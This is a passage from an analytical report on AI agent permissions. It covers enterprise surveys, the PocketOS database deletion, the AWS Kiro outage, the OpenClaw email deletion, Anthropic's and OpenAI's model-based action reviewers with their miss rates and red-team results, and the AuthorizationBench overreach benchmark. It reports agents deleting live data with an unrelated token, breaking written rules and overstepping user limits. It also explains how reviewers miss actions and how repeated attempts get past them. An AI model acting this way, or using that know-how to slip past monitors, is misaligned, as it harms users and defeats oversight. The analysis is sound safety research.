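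The 62% is harder to interpret because it depends on what respondents thought the "right" safeguards were. A respondent whose firm started with reasonable limits and improved them later could honestly agree with the statement. People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content.

A quarter of respondents chose explicit limits, but others may also have them, because each respondent could name only two controls. If the list had six, the average control would be chosen by 33% of respondents even if every firm used all six. Containment from outside the AI was a separate and more popular answer, and it can include sandboxes and firewalls, which also restrict access. The ranking is still informative, because explicit limits came last even though 69% said that limiting access matters more than trying to predict every threat.

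The wording of the question made a large difference. While 84% of respondents said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

The same problem affects comparisons between surveys. Netskope (2026), a security vendor, reports that only 7% of organisations have governance that enforces policy in real time. Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026) reports that Delinea, which sells identity security, found that about 51% check AI access against policy in real time. The two figures can't both describe the same thing. In Delinea's survey, 99.7% also said they had a formal policy on what data AI may access, so about half had written rules that nothing enforced at the moment of access.

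Reports of agents exceeding their limits vary as well. In Illumio's survey, 24% said AI had accessed data it should not have. The research firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). The figures probably differ in part because "beyond intended scope" covers much more than accessing the wrong data. Neither figure is a rate per agent or per task, and a firm with hundreds of agents is more likely to have seen at least one exceed its limits.

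### Who pays for a narrow scope

To limit an agent's access, someone has to work out what the agent needs, test a narrower credential, and respond when it blocks legitimate work. This effort is needed now, while the benefit is a lower chance of an accident later. The people who do the work may also see little of that benefit.

Let c be the cost of narrowing an agent's access, d the reduction in the yearly chance of a serious accident, and L the loss if one happens. Over a year, narrowing is worthwhile for the firm if

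d × L > c

If the team that runs the agent bears only a share s of the loss, it is worthwhile for the team if

s × d × L > c

Suppose narrowing an agent's access costs $3,000 in staff time and delays, and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million accident from 2% to 1%. This reduces the expected loss by $10,000 a year, so the firm should do it. But if nine-tenths of the loss would fall on customers, the support desk and other departments, the team making the decision saves only $1,000, which is less than the $3,000 cost, and will leave the access as it is.

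Firms won't quickly learn to correct this from experience. With these numbers, a team that doesn't restrict its agents' access still has a 98% chance of getting through the year without an accident, and it will finish its work sooner than a team that does. Managers can see the faster work but not the accidents that restrictions prevent.

The survey evidence is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Okta, which sells identity management, reports in its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) that 48% of organisations put innovation before security, and 61% of those with the least mature controls do. In Illumio's survey, 56% said they were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year earlier. Accepting more risk may be reasonable for some of them if the agents are valuable enough.

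Security departments often have no say in whether an agent is deployed. Chief information or technology officers approve 54.5% of agent deployments, while security chiefs can approve them in 15.8% of organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*. A technology chief would also have to answer for a serious accident, so these figures don't show that the person who approves an agent avoids the consequences.

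Letting the security department decide would create the opposite problem, too little access, because the department gets blamed for accidents and gets little credit for faster work. Oso describes firms that restrict agents until they are useless or keep them in beta indefinitely. Raghu Nandakumara, Illumio's vice president of industry strategy, argues in Zorz's report that the business leader who approved an agent's use should own the outcome. That would be an improvement, because the person who gains the speed would also bear more of the consequences of an accident, but it only works if that person knows how much access the agent has.

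### Whether firms tighten access later

A firm could reasonably start with broad access and narrow it once it has seen what the agent uses, because the right permissions are much easier to identify after a month of logs than on the first day. Nandakumara says organisations plan to restrict access when they understand an agent better, "but that day rarely comes". He blames the difficulty of defining limits and a reluctance to disrupt a useful workflow. This is his own view, not a finding of Illumio's survey.

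The best evidence that firms don't tighten access after granting it comes from a survey by KPMG and Cequence, a security vendor. Most organisations in the survey rely either on periodic policy reviews or on standing permissions that they set once and never revisit. These are different groups, since a firm that reviews access every quarter does tighten it later, at least in principle. The combined figure shows that continuous adjustment is unusual, but not that most firms never adjust access.

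Cequence found that organisations had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and that many of these pilots had real credentials that nobody revoked. Revoking them would not have interrupted any useful work. If firms often fail to remove access even then, they are unlikely to remove it quickly when an agent's users will complain.

In *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, Oso's founder recalls wanting to measure unused permissions for years but always having something more urgent to do. Oso specializes in permissions, so an ordinary firm presumably has even more reasons to put off measuring them.

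The claim that firms rarely tighten access on schedule is plausible, but none of these surveys tracked the same permissions over time. Firms do act after an accident, as PocketOS's hosting company and Amazon did.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, gave an account of the deletion the next day, and the hosting company, Railway, later published its own.

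According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, and searched for a token that would let it do so. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

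Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could perform any operation in the account. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this and offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make this choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

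They are partly talking about different things. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work. For limiting what a token can do, he mentions only OAuth, which Railway designed for outside apps. A token confined to staging would have prevented this deletion. But if Crane needed to manage the live service's domains, a token confined to the live environment might still have been able to delete the database there.

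Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions made through its API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Customers' automated scripts relied on the API to carry out any request they sent, and the agent's request looked no different from theirs.

Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. The agent had written instructions not to take destructive actions unless the user asked for them, but it broke them. Afterwards it listed the rules it had broken in what Crane calls a confession. The list shows that the rules were in the text available to the model, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted.

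The first losses fell on people who weren't involved. Deleting the volume had also removed access to the backups stored with it, so the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. That Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered all the data.

After the accident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups too. It also promised to review how it presents the choice of token. The delay doesn't narrow anyone's access, so an agent with the same token could still delete a database, but the owner would now have two days to get it back. The delay adds no approval requests and barely slows legitimate work, so customers have little reason to want it removed.

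The incentive argument doesn't explain this case very well. Crane created the token and also suffered much of the loss, so s was high. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. Better information when the token was created would probably have helped more than a stronger incentive to be careful.

### The AWS disruption

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, use to track their spending, went down for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to four people cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

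Amazon disputes the emphasis. It says the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, prompted no customer inquiries and resulted from user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

The two accounts mostly agree about Kiro's access. Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The excess permissions therefore came from the engineer's own role, which Kiro inherited.

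Amazon is right that a person with that role could also have deleted the environment, but the role was presumably too broad before Kiro used it. If the newspaper's sources are correct, Kiro chose to delete the environment. Calling the event a user error or an AI error makes little practical difference, because a narrower role would have prevented it.

The Financial Times reported that the engineers didn't require a second person's approval, although AWS normally would for such a change. Amazon said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. Either someone approved the deletion or someone had changed the default, and Amazon doesn't say which. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI resolve the issue without intervention, which makes a changed default more likely.

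Employees also described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon told the Financial Times that this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The public accounts aren't detailed enough to show what access Q Developer had.

Afterwards, Amazon required peer review for access to its production (live) systems and added staff training. Peer review restores the missing approval step, although a colleague who has to approve many requests could tire of them. Amazon says it added numerous safeguards but mentions no change to the roles its agents inherit.

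Amazon also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely, the Financial Times reported. Such a target rewards engineers for using an agent, regardless of how much access it has. By November 2026, Amazon had revised its engineering guidelines to emphasize results for customers over how much AI its engineers use, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026).

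Narrower access is practical for some of the same company's work. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms on Kiro's live systems and recommends what to do, while an engineer decides. Because 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, the team can require approval for the rest without delaying most of the work. Access is easier to limit this way for an agent that diagnoses problems than for one that fixes them. In December, the engineers had asked Kiro to make changes, which it couldn't have done with a read-only role.

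## Replacing the human approver with a model

After the Cost Explorer disruption, Amazon required a second person to approve changes to its live systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead given most approvals in their coding agents to a second model. Anthropic's version, auto mode, started in March 2026 as an option mainly for people who ran Claude Code with no approvals. By the end of September, it was the default on every plan.

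### One action through auto mode

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", a request that led to one of the incidents in Anthropic's log. The agent searches the project for mentions of old branches, edits a script that uses one, and then tries to delete a batch of branches from the shared server. The design Anthropic described in March handles each of these three actions differently.

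The search runs immediately because its tool is on a fixed allow list of tools that can't change anything. The edit also runs without review, because the file is inside the project folder and the user can inspect and undo the change later. The deletion is a shell command that no earlier rule settles, so it goes to the model reviewer.

The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. If the filter flags it, the same model gets the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

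Both stages apply rules written in ordinary prose. The March version had more than twenty block rules against actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs and searching for usable passwords. Its rules also required the reviewer to treat the user's requests as authorised and the agent's own choices as unauthorised. The request "Clean up old branches" doesn't mention the shared server, and the deletion is hard to reverse, so the reviewer should block it.

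The agent then receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. It might delete only the local copies, or ask the user. After 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to answer permission requests again.

In March, a run with no user present ended when it reached that limit. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent now keeps working. Repeated attempts give the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of twenty 98% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a reviewer that blocks a command once will probably block it again, but an agent can also vary what it tries.

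### Why the reviewer doesn't read the agent's reasoning

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the results that tools return.

Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what the reviewer sees because it wanted the decision to depend on the action itself. Otherwise, an agent trying to delete a file might write that the user had implicitly approved this earlier, and the reviewer might accept the claim.

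Attackers' text reaches the agent through tool results. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to comply. The reviewer receives the agent's command but not the file. The user didn't ask for passwords to be sent to an outside address, and that should be enough for the reviewer to block the command. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

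Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. When the reviewer also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on real cases of overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The chosen design gives the reviewer too little information. If an agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. For example, Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the reviewer.

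Agents that delegate work raise a similar problem. A sub-agent receives instructions from another agent where a user's message would normally be, so everything it does looks authorised. The reviewer therefore also checks the task when the first agent hands it over, because at that point the reviewer can still compare it with what the user said.

### The error rates in March

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. A false positive is a harmless action the reviewer blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous action it allows.

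| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions the first stage flagged, so it can clear an action but can't catch one the first stage missed. It removed about 95% of the false alarms, but the share of overreach that got through more than doubled.

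Anthropic had a practical reason to accept this. At a false-positive rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would have to answer requests again. At 0.4%, that would take about 5,000 actions. A stricter reviewer would have been safer per action, but it would have interrupted work more often, and some users would have switched it off.

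The 17% figure corresponds to about 9 of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Unnoticed overreach may be harder for a model to detect too.

Even a 0.4% false-positive rate can mean that most refusals are wrong, because few actions are dangerous. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The reviewer blocks about 8 of them and also about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six refusals are mistakes. Each mistake does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way. But users can approve blocked actions from a list of recent refusals, and someone who has learned that refusals are usually wrong may approve the next blocked action without much thought.

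### Mistaking a related request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified what was dangerous about the action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

For example, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the code's history on the shared server. The reviewer identifies the force push but treats the request to clean up as permission for it. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

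Someone who asks for a bug fix has agreed to changes in files they never named, and a reviewer that required explicit consent for every step would block nearly everything. The reviewer therefore has to infer what the user permitted from evidence about what the user wanted. An ordinary access rule requires no such inference, because someone has already written down what it permits.

Anthropic's current rules require more specific consent. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" isn't enough. An approval covers one action unless the user says it applies to later ones too.

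The reviewer also enforces limits that users state in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes that the default rules would allow, and the agent can't lift the limit by deciding that some condition has been met. An instruction such as "ask me first" therefore has more force than it would if only the agent read it. But the limit isn't stored as a rule. The reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code drops the message that set it when shortening a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

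Outside tests have found weaknesses as well. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes AmPermBench as a test of whether an automated reviewer recognises which actions need approval under a written policy, with a focus on actions that go beyond the task. Model reviewers miss some of its ambiguous cases. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites external testing in which auto mode missed more than Anthropic had reported and many actions never reached the reviewer. A test full of ambiguous requests will produce more misses than normal work, but people do give agents vague instructions, and overreach often starts with one.

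### Hard denies and deny rules

By August, Anthropic had added rules that the user's consent can't override. Anthropic's configuration guide sorts the reviewer's rules into four tiers:

1. A hard deny blocks the action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending data or secrets to outsiders.
2. A soft deny blocks destructive actions such as force pushes, unless an exception or the user's request clears them.
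3. An allow entry makes an exception to a soft deny.
4. A request that specifically describes the action clears any soft deny that remains.

A user who wants to do something a hard deny forbids has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This prevents mistakes about consent from allowing the worst leaks, but a model still decides whether a command counts as a leak, and the hard deny has no effect on leaks the model fails to recognise.

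A deny rule in Claude Code's permission settings blocks every command that matches its text before the reviewing model receives it. The model can sometimes recognise a disguised command that no text pattern would catch. Firms can use both, and should do so for the few actions that must never happen.

The reviewer's rules can also erode. A company can add a soft deny for all its developers, but any developer can override it with an allow entry, and Anthropic says the combination is not "a hard policy boundary". Someone who writes a personal list of hard denies and leaves out the marker that includes the defaults removes the built-in rule against leaking data.

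### The evidence from August

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it published a comparison of user sessions in auto mode and sessions with manual approval. The sessions were from May and June 2026, had been flagged for review by Anthropic's safety systems, and came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant something on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity.

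These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, perhaps because agents in auto mode run for longer. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, making manual approval slightly safer. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session.

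Users also chose their own mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic recommends. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes an engineer at Gusto who switches from auto mode to approving each call by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions have more potential for serious harm, whoever approves the actions. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't separate the effect of the reviewer from the effect of the kind of work being done.

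The outside red-teaming avoids that problem because it tested the same reviewer on the same kinds of attack before and after a change. Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and withheld another set. After Anthropic adjusted the reviewer, the share of attacks the reviewer missed across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

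That figure includes attacks Anthropic had been able to study. The set it never received provides better evidence. On that set, the adjusted reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had missed before the adjustment, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. At those rates, a reviewer that initially missed 12 attacks in 100 would miss about 8 after the adjustment.

Most of the improvement came from giving the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository was public or private. Some of the earlier misses therefore happened because the reviewer lacked facts that a more capable model would have lacked too.

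### From research preview to default

| Date in 2026 | Change to auto mode |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Research preview for Claude Code on the Team plan |
| 10 July | Generally available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| 28 September | Default for Claude Code in the terminal and in the VS Code editor on every plan |
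| Late October | Default for new sessions in most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team |

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), still recommended using the mode in isolated environments. Less than five months later, the mode was the default on people's ordinary computers.

In August, auto mode was still optional for Enterprise customers, to give administrators time to review the change. Anthropic then extended the default to every plan and provider, according to its release notes for 28 September. Enterprise developers who open Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code now start in auto mode unless someone has chosen another setting. Administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode. In October, Anthropic promised to email Enterprise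 administrators before changing their default in the other Claude apps, but gave no date.

The default rules have changed too. In March, they blocked an agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch. The current rules allow it, although they still block force pushes and pushes that contain secrets. Anthropic has also added many new blocks, but this limit disappeared without any user changing a setting, whereas an allow rule that a user saves appears in their own settings file.

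### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex agent normally works inside a sandbox. In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which uses a model instead of a person to approve Codex's requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox itself doesn't change.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. The reviewer allows 713 of the remaining 720 and refuses 7. After four of the refusals, the agent finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops and asks the user, who therefore answers 3 requests instead of 720.

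| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Actions not settled by rules, other than reads and edits in the project | Actions that need approval, mainly to leave the sandbox |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages, tool calls and the project's written instructions | User messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's visible updates |
| After repeated refusals | The user answers requests after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
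| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The last row doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better, because synthetic cases can be easier to recognise than real ones. The reviewer missed only 0.7% of three kinds of synthetic prompt injection, but 9.8% once the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

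Auto-review approves about 99% of requests, while human users of Claude Code approve 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a model or a person is careless. OpenAI calculated its rate on requests that users had approved, and treats it as a measure of usability. If users approved some of those requests without thinking, the reviewer may have been right to refuse a few of them.

The two companies made opposite choices about whether the reviewer receives tool results. OpenAI's reviewer does, and it can also look things up, so it has more information, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

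Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from a testing company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The test compares the models' own resistance to attack much more than it compares the reviewers. With no reviewer, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Claude models, so the test provides very little evidence about auto mode. They succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with no reviewer, so Auto-review stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

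OpenAI's design depends on the sandbox being the right size, since the reviewer never checks what happens inside it. OpenAI advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox or add narrow rules rather than rely on the reviewer to keep approving them. But Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no approvals.

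### A restored check or a weaker limit

The case for model reviewers is that many users had already stopped checking. Before August, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and any review is an improvement for those sessions. Anthropic's paid testers let through 86% of dangerous commands, while the model reviewer let through 11%. At those rates, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions as one under manual approval before more of them got through. With a more attentive person who misses 40% and a model reviewer that misses 17%, it would have to attempt more than twice as many.

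Some users wanted this before Anthropic offered it. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he had started building a similar system, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. He dropped it when auto mode came out.

The case against auto mode starts with Anthropic's concession in March that it is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. At that time, those people had to opt in. As a default, auto mode also covers them, along with new users who have not formed a reviewing habit either way. It also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, even though a question would often be the easiest way to find out whether the user had consented.

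Replacing the human approver with a model also turns a formal limit into a judgment that is right most of the time. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and they don't expect systems of this kind to provide firm guarantees. Under manual approval, a command couldn't run until someone agreed to it, however little attention they paid. In auto mode, whether it runs depends on a model and rules that the company can change. The March tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Claude Code's reviewer now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so the published 17% may no longer apply.

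Anthropic, which makes these choices, benefits when the agent runs without stopping. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. There is no sign that Anthropic has set the reviewer carelessly. It would suffer from a well-publicised disaster, it published its own unflattering 17% figure, and Claude Code refuses an action when the review server returns no verdict. But Anthropic builds both the agent and the reviewer, decides how many false alarms are tolerable, and ran or commissioned most of the tests.

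On present evidence, a model reviewer catches more than a typical user does, and most people who leave auto mode on are probably safer for it. The larger risk is that firms will treat it as a reason to drop other limits. Among Anthropic's customers, Garner Health's development process no longer depends on hand-written lists of approved commands. But Nuro's engineers kept deny rules for the most dangerous commands, and Gusto first sends its agents' tool calls through a separate system that limits their permissions. Those limits may still stop an action that the reviewer wrongly approves.

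Michael and Roesner noticed a more cautious approach in ChatGPT, where a model seemed only to add restrictions to the user's permissions. A reviewer that can only refuse can't weaken a formal limit, but it doesn't reduce the number of requests. Claude, by contrast, acted without the approval its settings required, and when they asked why, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. That system is separate from auto mode, but if the chatbot's explanation is accurate, it made much the same mistake that auto mode makes most often.

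### Why people did as well in Yan's experiment

In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action blocked slightly more overreach than people who handled only the requests a model referred to them, though chance could easily explain the difference. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, did far worse than its model.

Part of the explanation is that Yan's model referred every case of overreach to the participant instead of making the final decision, and participants approved nearly half of them. If the system had refused everything the model flagged, as auto mode does, it would have blocked all the overreach, along with three necessary actions. The experiment therefore compares two ways of asking people and provides little evidence about whether a model should decide.

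The conditions also suited human reviewers. The session was short and in plain language, so they didn't have to stay alert through hundreds of requests or work out what a shell command would do.

The type of task probably mattered as well. A model can often determine whether a command erases a database better than a tired developer can, but whether to buy a $25 airport lounge pass depends on what the user wants, which is for the user to say. Some of Anthropic's customers make a similar distinction. Zhou goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, and an engineering manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

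### Predicting what the user would say

A model could handle more of these personal decisions if it knew the user's preferences. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data they would let an agent share in various situations. They then trained a system to predict each person's answers from that person's earlier choices and those of people who answered similarly.

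The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those it was confident about. Its accuracy was 66.9% when it had no record of a person's earlier choices. Adding their choices from one to four earlier requests improved accuracy by 10.8%, so the predictions would become more useful after a new user had answered only a few requests.

A model that predicts a user's decisions would allow an action because that user has allowed similar ones, even if they haven't mentioned it in the current conversation. Auto mode's reviewer instead looks for consent in that conversation and applies much the same rules to everyone. Prediction could work well for routine choices, such as whether a travel tool may have the user's date of birth. It suits rare and destructive actions much less, because there are few earlier choices to learn from.

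A system that imitates people's choices will also repeat their mistakes. Wu, Yang and colleagues found that participants often granted too much access or too little. Those participants were at least thinking about privacy when they made each choice, unlike people who click through approvals on a busy workday.

The system's precision was 92.8%, which probably means that users would have refused about 7 of every 100 permissions it granted. Users would notice a wrong refusal when the task failed, but they might never learn that the agent had shared something they wanted to keep private.

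## Whether agents stay within what they were asked to do

Broad permissions would do little harm if agents reliably kept to what their users wanted. If an agent with a full-access token for a mailbox could be relied on to only archive newsletters, nobody would need to narrow the token or answer approval requests. An agent's restraint also matters when a model reviews its actions. The number of dangerous actions that get through is the number the agent attempts multiplied by the share the reviewer misses, so halving the attempts helps as much as halving the share missed.

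### The OpenClaw email deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her main inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. According to Krebs on Security (2026), she ordered it to stop by instant message, but had to run to the computer to halt it.

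The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. It failed during "compaction" of the larger one, according to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*. Compaction shortens the earlier part of a conversation to give the model room to continue, and Dataconomy reports that the process removed Yue's safety constraint. If that is right, the model no longer had her instruction, so it couldn't have considered and rejected it. Testing could have revealed this problem only if the test inbox was also large enough to trigger compaction.

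Yue had given the agent a written limit, but nothing enforced it. Either a token without deletion rights or an approval gate in the program around the model would have stopped the agent, regardless of what remained in the model's context. Her orders to stop had the same weakness as her original instruction, since they also reached the agent as text. Revoking the agent's token at the mail service would have worked even if the model followed none of her messages.

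### AuthorizationBench

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents overreach. They collected 44 documented cases of overreach. For each, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions the instruction did not authorise. They then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure to create 242 more tasks, for a total of 286.

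In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. One agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, and then reported the correct fix. It completed the task but overreached, because the user had asked it to consult the forum, not to post there.

The test environment allowed the unauthorised actions by design, but each task could be finished without them. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused requests for anything out of scope. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop), for a total of 6,864 runs.

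The agents overreached in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's framework.

| Model | Overreach at low effort | Overreach at high effort | Runs in which the agent asked the user before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 8% |
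| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 30% |

The overall rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both changed by statistically significant amounts, but in opposite directions.

In 87 pairs of otherwise matching tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). The ordinary pressures included vague instructions, an urgent-looking item next to the one the user had mentioned, and a shortcut with fewer steps than the permitted route. Agents plausibly overreached more in these cases because developers train models to distrust planted instructions, while a shortcut doesn't look suspicious. But the malicious text was fixed in advance, and a real attacker could keep rewriting it until something worked, so the result doesn't show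 that attacks are the smaller danger.

Agents overreached about as often in runs where they finished the task (19.1%) as in runs where they didn't (19.7%). Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework, the correlation between completion rate and overreach rate was zero to two decimal places (p = 0.99). This correlation is weaker evidence than the run-level comparison, because 19 of the 24 combinations completed between 93% and 97% of their tasks, which leaves little variation to correlate.

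### Why one in five is not an everyday rate

Every task in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark comes from a case in which an agent had already overreached, or from a variation on one, and puts the agent under some pressure to do the same. The benchmark therefore doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them.

The everyday rate of overreach depends on how often ordinary work contains such a temptation, which no study has measured. As a made-up example, suppose one task in twenty does, and agents never overreach in the rest. The rate would then be 0.05 × 19.2%, or about 1%, and someone who delegates 50 tasks a week would see overreach about once every two weeks.

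The benchmark may also miss some overreach. The judge, another AI model, checked only for the actions listed for each task, so it didn't count anything else the agent did without authority. Each run had a five-minute deadline, which leaves out problems that develop over a long session, as Yue's did.

Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and framework. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, 47% of these sets of three would contain at least one case. Only 24.3% did, although agents performed about as well on these 30 tasks as on the full set. Overreach therefore tends to recur when the same agent repeats the same task. A user who has watched an agent handle a task properly has some reason to expect the same next time, but less reason to trust it with a different task.

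### When nobody states the boundary

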